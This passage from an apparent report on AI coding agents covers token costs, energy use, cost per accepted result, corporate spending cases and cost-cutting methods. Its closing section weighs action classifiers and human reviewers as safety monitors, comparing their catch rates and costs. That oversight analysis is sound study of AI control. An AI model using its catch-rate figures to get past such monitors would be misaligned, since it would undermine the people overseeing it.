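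The 502-terabyte figure is a deliberate worst case, since no provider has to keep every session in memory for days. Discarding a session's cache after an idle hour would reduce the requirement to 141 terabytes and raise the share of calls that must process their whole context again only from 4.1% to 4.5%. The time sessions spend waiting still helps explain why cached context expires and why Anthropic charges more to store it for an hour than for five minutes.

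An agent working without its user still waits for its tools. Within a single request, tools took up about 60% of the time in the coding logs and the model about 40%. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. Luo and colleagues found that the two GPUs in a server running one agent at a time drew about 800 watts while the model was generating and about 150 watts during tool calls. A commercial provider can fill these gaps with other customers' requests, but the waiting agent's cache still occupies memory unless the provider moves or discards it.

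### Energy per task

Luo and colleagues made the fullest recent measurements of an agent's energy use. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and metered the whole server, including fans and power supplies. A task used 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) on average, compared with 313 kilojoules for a competition mathematics problem. Metering only the GPUs would have missed about 44% of the energy. Later turns generally used more energy than earlier ones because they took longer as the context grew, while the server's power draw barely changed.

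The figure of 0.83 kilowatt-hours can't be applied directly to commercial agents. The server handled one task at a time, which is inefficient. It used 63 times as much energy per output token running the agent this way as it did answering many ordinary chat requests at once. But the leading commercial models may be much larger than one with 27 billion parameters, and no comparable figures have been published for them.

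A run's energy use isn't proportional to its price. *Long Live the Librarian!* estimated how much GPU energy each kind of token used for one model on Nvidia's older A100 processor. An output token used 967 millijoules, a fresh input token 30.5 and a cached one 1.36. Output used about 700 times as much energy as a cached read, whereas on Opus 5.5 it costs 100 times as much. By these estimates, output would account for 68% of the energy in the 100-turn example but only 23% of the bill with caching. In a 400-turn run, cached reads would use more energy than output, as well as costing more.

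By the same estimates, the 100-turn run would use only about 71 kilojoules, roughly a fortieth of what Luo and colleagues measured for tasks with a similar amount of output. The model, the processor and what the researchers metered all differ, so a single figure for the energy of "an agent task" is hard to interpret without those details. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that, across five kinds of software work, energy use generally increased from a direct query to one agent, then two, then four.

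## When an agent is worth its cost

The bill for a run shows what a company paid for one attempt. To decide whether the agent was worth using, the company needs to know the full cost of a usable result, including failed attempts and the time people spent checking.

### Cost per accepted result

Suppose a run costs *r*, checking its result costs *v*, and a share *a* of results is good enough to accept. If attempts are independent, an accepted result takes 1/*a* attempts on average, so:

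cost per accepted result = (*r* + *v*) / *a*

If a run costs $20, a developer's time to check it costs $50, and the developer accepts half of the results, each accepted result costs $140. Cutting the cost of the run to $5 lowers this to $110, and even a free run would leave it at $100. Raising the accepted share to 80%, with the run still at $20, lowers it to $87.50, because each failure avoided saves the developer's time as well as the cost of the run.

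In this example, the agent is worth using if a person would charge more than $140 for the same job. The threshold is the same if the company tries the agent only once and gives the job to a person when it fails. The company then pays $70 for the attempt and, half the time, the person's fee. If that fee is above $140, this averages less than hiring the person every time.

Retries are rarely independent, since agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same jobs. If the agent always succeeds at half of the jobs and never at the other half, a company that gives up after one attempt still pays $140 per accepted result. If the company allows up to three attempts at each job, it pays $70 for each job the agent can do and $210 for each one it can't, or $280 per accepted result. If attempts were independent, the limit on retries would not change the average cost per accepted result.

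The formula also assumes that the developer catches every bad result. Let *g* be the share of runs that are really good, *m* the miss rate of the check, and *D* the damage that a bad result does if it gets through. If the check never rejects good work, the full cost is:

cost per good result = (*r* + *v* + (1 − *g*) × *m* × *D*) / *g*

The table shows the case where a run still costs $20 and has a 50% success rate, and each bad result that gets through does $1,000 of damage, for example by sending customers wrong invoices.

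| Check | Apparent cost per accepted result | Full cost per good result |
|---|---|---|
| $50, catches everything | $140 | $140 |
| $50, misses 10% of bad results | $127 | $240 |
| None | $20 | $1,040 |

If a company counts only the results it accepted, an agent looks better when the check misses more bad results. Even so, with the same run and the 10% miss rate, the $50 check is worth paying for only if an undetected bad result costs more than about $111. A company can therefore reasonably skip the check for an internal draft, but not for a payment.

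### What success rates do to the cost

The Remote Labor Index shows how much the accepted share can change in a year. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often agents' work on real paid freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

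The index counts acceptable results but does not measure their cost. If each attempt cost $70 to run and check, as in the example, an accepted result would have cost $2,800 at the 2025 acceptance rate and would cost about $170 at the 2026 rate. Many jobs that were clearly not worth giving to an agent in 2025 would now be worth it, even if the price of a run had not fallen.

The same calculation shows when a model that costs more per run costs less per accepted result. Suppose a run with Opus 5.5 costs $20 and checking costs $50. At a 21% success rate, an accepted result costs about $333. A run with Fable 5.2 could then cost up to about $88, more than four times as much, before its accepted results became more expensive. The November scores come from a company that sells two of the three models, and a client's own projects may be easier or harder than the index's.

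According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March. If the cost of an attempt had stayed the same, the cost of a completed task would have halved. Success rates also differ between jobs in the same workplace. At $70 an attempt, the 79% success rate on checks of training runs would mean about $89 per completed task, and the 25% rate on code for running finished models would mean $280. An average across all of a company's uses can therefore hide some that lose money. These rates also leave out the value of unfinished work that a researcher could complete.

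### Spending and output at JetBrains

Few companies can calculate cost per accepted result, because their billing records don't show how many tokens each task used. Many instead compare total token spending with total output. Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely the two are related by following 404 engineers at JetBrains from 29 June to 2 August 2026. The company's internal gateway counted the tokens each engineer's coding agents used, and its code repositories recorded their commits (saved changes to the code).

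In a week when an engineer used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. In a week when they made twice their usual number of commits, they used only about 20% more tokens. If tokens and commits rose in proportion, both figures would be 100%.

The researchers also sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as a week at the 10th. The same engineers tended to be the heavy users throughout. An engineer's identity accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly tokens within the sample, but role and team did not help predict a new engineer's use.

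If doubling spending caused the 10% increase in commits, the extra tokens would be poor value by this measure. Suppose an engineer makes eight commits in a week, the median in the study, and their agents cost $500. The average commit then costs $62.50 in tokens. Doubling the spending would add about 0.8 of a commit, so each extra commit would cost roughly $625, ten times the average. A company deciding whether to raise its budget needs this cost per extra commit, which it can't get by dividing its bill by the number of commits.

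However, the study can't show that spending caused the extra commits, because the engineers chose how much to use their agents. A busy week can increase both commits and agent use, which would make spending look more productive than it is. A hard problem can take many tokens and lead to few commits, which would make spending look less productive than it is. Comparing each engineer with themselves removes lasting differences between people but not these week-to-week changes. A company would have to assign different budgets at random to find their effect.

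Agarwal and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the weak link between token use and commits. The first was that commits are a noisy measure of work, since one engineer may save in ten small steps what another saves in one. Twice the commits went with 20% more tokens, and correcting for this noise with the number of lines changed raised that figure to about 39%, still far from proportional. The second was that commits might come later than the token use that produced them, but the two were most closely related on the same day, and the relationship disappeared after about four working days.

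Commits also don't measure code quality, and they leave out much of what agents do, including reviews of colleagues' work, design, research and experiments that an engineer abandons. By the study's best estimates, about two-fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on the spending unrelated to commits, because it includes the fixed cost of using an agent.

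An anonymous company survey suggests what technical employees got from some of the remaining tokens. In 89% of their evaluations of the coding agents, they said they had used the agent that week for something besides coding, most often data analysis, brainstorming or research. In 91%, they said it had saved them time, with a median of 10 hours that week. Some described fixing unfamiliar code or taking on jobs they would otherwise have put off.

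The respondents also reported losing time because of AI, which token bills don't include. Among those who described how they had lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output. More than half of those asked had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The figure of 10 hours saved is less reliable than the token counts, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-2025 tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster.

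JetBrains sells AI coding tools and employs some of the researchers, though the main finding is rather unfavorable to the product. Its engineers mostly work on established code, use was voluntary, and a new model introduced in the fourth week used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. A model release can therefore raise a company's tokens per commit even if no one changes how they work. The researchers recommend recording which task each agent session served, so that a company can calculate what its finished tasks cost.

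### Running costs and salaries

Practitioners disagree about whether this spending is large enough to matter. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered running costs negligible compared with the cost of expert labour, which justified using the most expensive models. Their agents took minutes to respond, but the teams said this was still about ten times as fast as people.

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him and also reports that some heavy users had token bills above $150,000 a month.

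The two sides describe different kinds of work. Most of the agents in the 2025 interviews stopped after a few steps and saved time for highly paid people. Even then, cost had driven some teams with high volumes of work to open models they could run themselves. One of these teams trained a model for infrastructure maintenance on graphics processors it already owned. Catanzaro's team does deep-learning research, which needs a great deal of computing power for training and experiments. His remark is weak evidence that agents cost more than the people who use them, because it doesn't separate the cost of that research from the cost of agents, and because Nvidia sells the processors.

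Spending on agents alone varies widely. At the software company that set out to double its output, Claude Code cost $856 per developer in April 2026, a small fraction of an engineer's monthly pay. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title as the November one. The November post gives a median of $2,400 a day, or about $50,000 over 21 working days. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

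The rise from August fits an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued the researchers' use at the prices OpenAI charges customers and estimated that this value was doubling roughly every month.

OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so these figures measure how much its researchers use agents rather than what the company spends on them. They also show what a customer would pay for the same usage. At $2,400 a day, an outside company would spend more on tokens than on most engineers' salaries, and the agents would have to produce at least as much value as another engineer. OpenAI may gain more from faster research than an ordinary software company would from faster coding, and it has a commercial interest in showing that heavy use is worthwhile.

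Most teams' costs were probably negligible in 2025, and many still are. But a team's costs can stop being negligible within months if it moves from short, supervised tasks to several agents working all day.

### Budgets and caps

In April 2026, The Information reported that Uber engineers using Claude Code had used up the company's AI budget for the whole year (Landymore). Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes it as the budget for AI coding and says it lasted four months. The overrun shows that Uber's forecast was wrong but doesn't prove that the money was wasted. Uber's chief operating officer did have doubts about the value of the spending, however. Agarwal and colleagues quote his remark that the link between token spending and features shipped to customers "is not there yet".

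A larger but less certain case involves a company that spent $500 million in a month after giving its staff unlimited access. Lichtenberg's article in *Fortune* identifies the company as Amazon. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in the same magazine two months later, attributes the story to Axios and doesn't name the company. The amount and the lack of limits are the same in both accounts, but it isn't safe to assume the company was Amazon.

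Smaller overruns happen in the same way. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had set his account to buy another $1,000 of tokens whenever it ran out, and found that his agent had used $1,000 over a weekend. Many of his employees need approval to exceed a spending limit, but he had no limit. He blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes and on conversations that drifted from what he wanted.

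Finance departments have started to control this spending more closely. PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026) reports that token spending by customers of the corporate-card company Ramp rose 20.7-fold in about a year, starting in June 2025. Ramp published that figure when it launched a product to control such spending, so it had a reason to stress the growth.

The consulting firm Accenture shows how hard it is to define a spending cap. From 1 October 2026, it centrally funded $29 a month per person for Claude, and employees had to charge anything above that to a project, according to an internal announcement obtained by 404 Media. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on its people's access to AI. Both accounts could be true, because employees with a project to charge could carry on as before, while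 those without one would in effect be limited to $29 a month.

In the opinion piece *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) and Joe Mohen describe the Accenture policy and argue against such rationing. Their main point is that companies should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, instead of asking how many tokens each employee should get. One company in their portfolio was quoted $60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built one did it with agents in three days, for a few hundred dollars in tokens. They add that a typical office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses only about $6 of AI a month, and that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from falling behind.

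Cohen and Mohen are right to ask about finished work, and their website would still be a bargain if the employees' nine days of labour had cost $1,000 a day. But we can't tell from one successful project how many others failed. A company that spent the same amount on each of ten such attempts and got one usable website would have paid more than the agency's quote. Their argument also fits office workers, whose use costs little, better than people who run agents all day, who are the most affected by a cap.

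In the JetBrains data, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a cap on each person's use would fall mainly on them. About 36% of their use did not vary with their commits, compared with just over half for the lighter users. A cap would reduce some spending that produced nothing and some that produced useful work, and a manager can't distinguish the two from token counts alone. A cap can still prevent an accident like the one at Maxio, where nobody had decided to spend the money.

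Spending targets have the opposite problem. At Amazon, employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, which the company closed in May. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's software engineers dated 27 October, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use and similar measures "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warns that using them as targets could raise costs. If engineers' work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing" and says they should explain why to their managers.

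Amazon still counts tokens, however. In the same memo, it tells engineers that these measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that it expects this to remain true for some time. It encourages managers to find out why the lightest users use so little, and to check whether the heaviest users' output has risen to match their use. JetBrains' data suggest that many heavy users would fail that test if output were measured in commits. Engineers there who spent twice as much as their colleagues made only about 8% more commits. The correlation may be stronger at Amazon, or with better measures of output, but a manager who expected output to rise in line with tokens would probably misjudge many engineers.

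### Does cost rise faster than task length?

A person's pay for a task rises roughly in proportion to its length, but an agent's cost rises faster. Longer runs cost more per turn because the agent rereads a longer history. They also fail more often, which increases the amount spent on failed runs for each success.

The table combines the two effects, using the earlier costs for a run on Claude Opus 5.5 with caching. It is based on four assumptions: the agent completes half of its 200-turn tasks, success rates follow the constant-failure formula, failed runs go to full length, and checking is free.

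| Turns | Cost of one run | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per success for each 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.43 | 71% | $6.27 | $6.27 |
| 200 | $12.77 | 50% | $25.54 | $12.77 |
| 400 | $41.45 | 25% | $165.80 | $41.45 |

A task four times as long costs about 26 times as much per success. Ord now thinks the failure rate falls during a run. If so, the 400-turn task succeeds 35% of the time and costs about $119, still 17 to 19 times as much as the short one. Compaction would further slow the growth in cost by keeping the history short.

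An agent whose cost rises steeply can still be cheap if the cost starts low. If the 200-turn task would take a person 10 hours at $100 an hour, the person costs $1,000 and the agent's tokens cost about $26 per success. At these prices, the time a developer spends checking the work matters far more than the tokens. Cost becomes a limit sooner for agents that use many more tokens for each hour the task would take a person, or on tasks far beyond what the agent can usually finish.

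Ord has also asked whether agents become more expensive per hour of human work as new models take on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he divides the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need for the same task. Using METR's charts of performance against spending, he found signs that this hourly cost had been rising for leading models and had come close to human pay for some of them. If the rise continued, agents might be able to do week-long tasks well before it made financial sense to use them.

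This hourly cost is for an agent at the limit of its ability, where it fails half the time. The table shows why the same agent would be much cheaper per hour on shorter tasks. The price of a given ability also tends to fall after a model first reaches it, so a task that is too expensive with today's best model may be affordable with a cheaper one next year. These objections make high frontier costs look more temporary, but they don't rule out the trend Ord describes, in which the longest tasks are always expensive when agents first become able to do them.

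OpenAI's spending can't settle the question. Its researchers' token use has recently doubled about every month, much faster than METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, but some of that growth may come from giving agents more tasks as well as longer ones. Estimates from Gartner, a research firm, point in opposite directions on cost. In a March 2026 release, Gartner reported that agents can need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, a finding Lichtenberg cites. It also predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost AI providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025.

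### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The figure is a forecast with a year still to run, although people often quote it as a measured failure rate.

Events so far support Gartner's reasons better than its number. In a survey by WitnessAI, which sells tools for overseeing companies' AI use, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. A third said this happened mostly or always. Uber's overrun and Accenture's new funding rule fit this pattern. But a project can go over budget and still continue. Ramp's customers were spending far more on tokens in 2026 than a year earlier, although total spending could also rise while many projects ended,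 if the remaining ones grew quickly enough.

Surveys of working agents can't test the forecast either. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 83% of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agent. But all of them had a system in production or a pilot, so the figure excludes teams that had already cancelled their projects.

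## How practitioners lower the cost of runs

The cost of an agent's run depends mostly on how many turns it takes, because the model rereads the history on every turn. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) analysed 600 public runs of coding agents and found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in log cost between runs, while the average size of a tool result accounted for 4%. Kumar did not show that agents could skip turns and still succeed.

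A company can sometimes cut its bill by changing the harness and keeping the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents in the OpenCode harness averaged about two turns per task in which they took no action, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose, a harness with a similar success rate. Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison in which the cost per merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model.

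Most methods try to make each turn cheaper. The saving disappears if the agent then takes more turns or fails more often, so the figure to compare is the billed cost per accepted result.

### Keeping the start of the context unchanged

A change to the context invalidates the cache for everything after it, so harnesses put the standing instructions and tool descriptions first, keep them identical on every turn, and add new material at the end. Claude Code and Codex use caching by default. In the runs Kumar analysed, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and pricing them all at the full input rate would have overstated the cost about sevenfold.

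Even a small change, such as updating the time in the standing instructions, can defeat caching on every turn. Deleting old material has a similar effect. Suppose the harness deletes a 20,000-token file that follows the first 20,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context. The provider must store the 160,000 tokens after the file again, which costs $0.80 on Claude Opus 5.5. Each later turn costs $0.004 less, so the deletion saves money overall only after about 190 turns.

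### Summarising and trimming old context

Compaction, which harnesses apply automatically, pays for itself sooner because it replaces almost all of the context at once. If the harness in this example keeps the first 20,000 tokens and the model condenses the rest into a 10,000-token summary, writing and storing the summary costs about $0.29. Each later turn then costs about $0.034 less, so the savings cover that cost in about nine turns. But the agent may have to look up details that the summary left out, and a mistake in the summary can mislead it for the rest of the run.

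Other tools shorten each tool result before the model reads it. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026), of the company PointFive, measured how three of these tools affected real bills. They had Claude Code do 103 tasks in seven codebases with three Claude models, with and without each tool, for 2,908 runs in total. The most aggressive tool, which ranks and condenses search results, removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8% (plausible range 2.8% to 11.3%). Success rates were between 96% and 98% with and without the tools.

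Tool output made up only 3.3% of the cost of these runs, so removing 38.4% of it could save about 1.3% of the total at best. Agents using the tool also took slightly more turns, repeated more searches, and spent more on diagnosis and testing. In the runs that Weinberger and Hozez broke down by phase, the added diagnosis and testing cost about four times what the tool had saved on searching. They did not test whether the missing text caused the extra work.

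A simpler tool, which shortens command output by fixed rules, cut the bill by 2.7%, but the saving was uncertain in the tasks the researchers set aside to confirm their results. The third tool, Headroom, which intercepts requests to the provider, raised the bill by 48.4%. In a separate test with Codex, Headroom lowered the estimated cost by 12.5% with an equal success rate, though the runs took more than three times as long. A company would have to test such a tool in its own harness to know whether it saves money.

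The main tests used short tasks, averaging about 4.5 turns, so trimming had little time to reduce costs. But trimming did not save money in a separate set of 529 longer sessions either, where an earlier version of the aggressive tool raised costs by 6.5%.

Trimming can also cause errors. Agents sometimes send search results straight to another program to count the matches in each file, and that program then counts lines in the condensed results instead of the full ones. Some agents edit code by quoting the exact text they want to replace, which fails if trimming has altered that text. In a small test, 27 of 40 such edits could be applied when the model had seen the full context, compared with 15 of 40 when it had seen a compressed version.

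Weinberger and Hozez then gave the model exact extracts from the files it had to edit. Compressing the rest of the context made each attempt 17% cheaper, but the model solved only 2 of 29 tasks instead of 5, so each solved task cost about twice as much. A company that tracked only cost per attempt would have recorded a saving. The drop in solved tasks could be due to chance.

### Loading tool descriptions only when needed

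An agent's first context normally describes every tool, including those the agent will never use. Weinberger and Hozez attribute about 75% of the cost of their short runs to standing instructions and tool descriptions. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found that leaving out unneeded descriptions was the most reliable saving, because it removes the same block of text from every turn. Compressing other content saved only about 2% per turn, but this saving grew with the length of the session and exceeded the saving from omitted descriptions at about the sixth turn.

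If half of the first 20,000 tokens describe tools the agent doesn't need, removing those 10,000 tokens cuts the cost on Opus 5.5 by 28% for the five-turn invoice repair and by 6% for the 100-turn run.

The agent may need a tool that was removed. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system that learns from past tasks which tools to remove, periodically reviews its choices and restores any tools it removed by mistake. If the harness restores a tool's description at the start of the context during a run, it invalidates the cache, so adding the description at the end is cheaper.

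### Sending work to cheaper models

A harness can send easy steps to a model with a lower list price, but that model may use more tokens. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of single questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more over all nine sets. In the most extreme case, the model with the lower list price cost 28 times as much as the other.

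The main cause of the reversals was the models' reasoning. When Chen and colleagues left out its cost, the number of reversals fell by 70%. The amount of reasoning on the same question also varied up to 9.7-fold between runs of the same model, so one trial of each model is a poor basis for choosing between them. These results came from single questions rather than agent runs. A revised version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* covers 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, and reports the share of reversals as 32%.

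Switching models partway through a run also adds cost because models don't share a cache. With 200,000 tokens of history in the cache, a typical step on Opus 5.5 costs about $0.05. A cheaper model priced at $1 per million input tokens would cost $0.20 just to read that history for the first time. Routing therefore works best for separate jobs that need little of the history. Even so, delegating work raised costs in half of the settings Kumar evaluated.

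### Lowering reasoning effort

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting, and the default isn't necessarily cheap. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort with "adaptive" thinking, and defaults differ even between models from the same provider.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on four benchmarks, two of them for agents. To isolate wasted spending, they compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every level. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 4.5 times as much at extra-high effort as at low effort on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems than SWE-bench Verified, and made 28 model calls per task instead of 15. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it cost 2.5 times as much.

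Turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on low, because the agent may take more turns to make up for thinking less in each one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 on low, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Harder tasks may still need high effort, but the models did no better than chance at picking a suitable effort level from the task description. Sun and colleagues got better results by starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only after a failed check. The table compares this approach on Terminal-Bench with always using the highest level, including the cost of both attempts.

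| Model | Success at highest effort | Success when starting low | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

A fourth model also cost less, while the other four solved more tasks at a higher cost. The comparison favours starting low because that method gets two attempts, while the highest setting gets one. It also relies on the benchmark's tests to detect failures, and a company's checks may miss some of them.

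### Describing the task well

The user's description of the task also affects the cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested this with five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and one model, Kimi K3. Each task had 12 descriptions, ranging from raw test output to an exact statement of the solution. The model worked from each description 15 times at each of three effort levels, for 2,700 runs in total.

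A full specification had eight sections, including requirements, edge cases and examples of correct behaviour. Cutting it down to a plain account of what the user needed raised the cost per run by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%, with no measurable effect on the success rate. The increase in cost ranged from 13% to 115% across the five tasks. With so few tasks, the average increase is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%, and a 95% interval would include zero.

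Removing the concrete examples from the description increased the number of turns by 7%, while removing the general success criteria made no measurable difference, so length was not what mattered. Among descriptions that didn't give away the solution, raw output from the failing test led to the cheapest runs on four of the five tasks at low effort. For the invoice bug, the developer would do well to include the failing case, with the expected and actual totals.

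Smékal also tried to predict what a new task would cost with different descriptions and effort levels. Estimates based only on the other four tasks had a median error of 161%. One trial run of the new task, costing $0.11, reduced this to 36%, and ten reduced it to 25%. The correlation between predicted and actual costs of individual runs was 0.72 after one trial, compared with at most 0.39 when Bai and colleagues asked models to forecast their own token use. A trial is most useful for a job that a company will run many times, because the trial may already produce the result of a one-off job.

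### Stopping runs early

Agents often continue working after they have solved a task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested every version of the code that agents produced during their runs. In successful runs by the two models they studied most closely, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. Across all the models, later edits permanently broke a correct version in 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached one.

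An agent can't avoid all of those steps, because it doesn't have the hidden tests that show when its code is correct. It spent about half or more of the steps checking its work. Even in runs that eventually reached a correct version, the first edit was wrong between 18% and 62% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. An agent that always stopped after its first edit would therefore fail many tasks it can solve.

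To stop hopeless runs, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to predict failure from an agent's three latest actions and their results. The monitor checks the run at the fifth step and every third step after that, and stops it if the predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. The costs in the table include the monitoring.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Change in cost per success | Successful runs kept |
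|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, total spending fell by about 45%, but the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. If people then had to do those 40 jobs, paying them could easily cost more than the monitor saved. Liang and colleagues also priced cached input at the full rate, so the dollar savings would be smaller with caching. Using larger general-purpose models as monitors raised the cost per success on SWE-bench Verified by 8% to 117%.

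Deciding when to stop a run and start again is even harder. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs, including many repeated attempts at the same tasks. After 20,000 tokens, their monitors could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but they did no better than chance at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting it. Liang and colleagues ran each task only once with each model, so their monitor may also have been detecting hard tasks rather than bad attempts. A company that can identify hard tasks in advance would save more by not giving them to the agent.

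Restarting works better if the new attempt keeps the old one's edits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues report that a monitor set to stop about 5% of otherwise successful runs saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens. When the monitor was set to stop more runs, keeping the edits raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% when starting from scratch.

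*EET* (2026) reports that using structured records of earlier tasks to decide when to stop a run cuts costs without lowering the success rate. With the older model GPT-5 mini in a simple harness, this method reduced the total cost of a benchmark from $16.07 to $12.96, while the success rate went from 55.6% to 56.6%.

### Limits on turns and money

A hard limit ends a run once it has used a set number of turns or amount of money, whether or not it is going well. This makes the maximum loss predictable, but it can cut off runs that were about to succeed. Smékal first limited runs to 60 turns, which stopped 112 of them. When he repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded. The lower limit had mostly stopped runs with sparse task descriptions, so it penalised users who wrote less.

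At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, a 60-turn run costs about $2.21 and a 120-turn run about $5.77. Stopping a run at 60 turns would save at most $3.56, but the company would have spent $2.21 without getting a result. If 108 of 112 stopped runs would have succeeded with more turns, raising the limit to 120 would cost at most about $3.70 per extra success, far less than most people would charge for the job.

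One compromise, which *EET* uses as a comparison, first limits a run to the number of turns within which a quarter of earlier runs finished, then allows one extension, up to the median. It still stops any run that needs more turns than the median.

Limits on turns and money can also take effect at very different points. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding benchmark, allowed agents 30 turns and $1 per round. Agents almost never reached the money limit, but some models often ran out of turns. A dollar limit is more direct for a company mainly worried about its bill, and a trial run can help set it. In Smékal's test, a budget of 1.9 times the cost predicted from one trial covered the average cost in 90% of settings, though individual runs could still exceed it.

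## How safety and cost constrain each other

A company can cut an agent's bill by removing checks, or pay more for extra ones. A check pays for itself when:

*s* × *q* × *H* > *K* + *F*

Here *s* is the share of harm the check catches, *q* is the chance that a run does harm, and *H* is the size of that harm. *K* is the price of checking the run, and *F* is the cost of the check's false alarms.

### When a check pays for itself

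As an illustration, suppose a run of 200 actions has a 0.2% chance of causing $20,000 of harm, an expected loss of $40. An action classifier with the 83% catch rate reported in Anthropic's studies would save about $33 and cost a dollar or two. A person who spent 30 seconds reading each action would need 100 minutes. At $100 an hour, that would cost $167, over four times the loss they could prevent.

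| Check | Cost per run | Expected saving if the harm is $20,000 | Expected saving if the harm is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that catches 83% | $1 to $2 | $33 | $830 |
| Person who catches 13.6% | $167 | $5 | $136 |
| Person who catches 90% | $167 | $36 | $900 |

With $500,000 at stake, human review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than about 17% of the harm. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% on average and exceeded that threshold only early in their sessions. Their catch rate was far lower after 50 prompts, a quarter of the way through a run of this length.

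Human review is worth even less when a classifier has already checked the run. The classifier cuts the expected loss from $1,000 to $170, so a reader who caught every remaining problem would barely cover their cost. A reader with the testers' 5% catch rate on commands that the classifier allowed would save about $9.

Human review costs less when people see fewer actions. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person, according to Vorwerck. At that rate, a person reads 20 of 200 actions, which costs about $17. With $500,000 at stake, the review is worth its cost if it prevents at least 1.7% of the expected harm. It can do so only if the dangerous action is among the 20.

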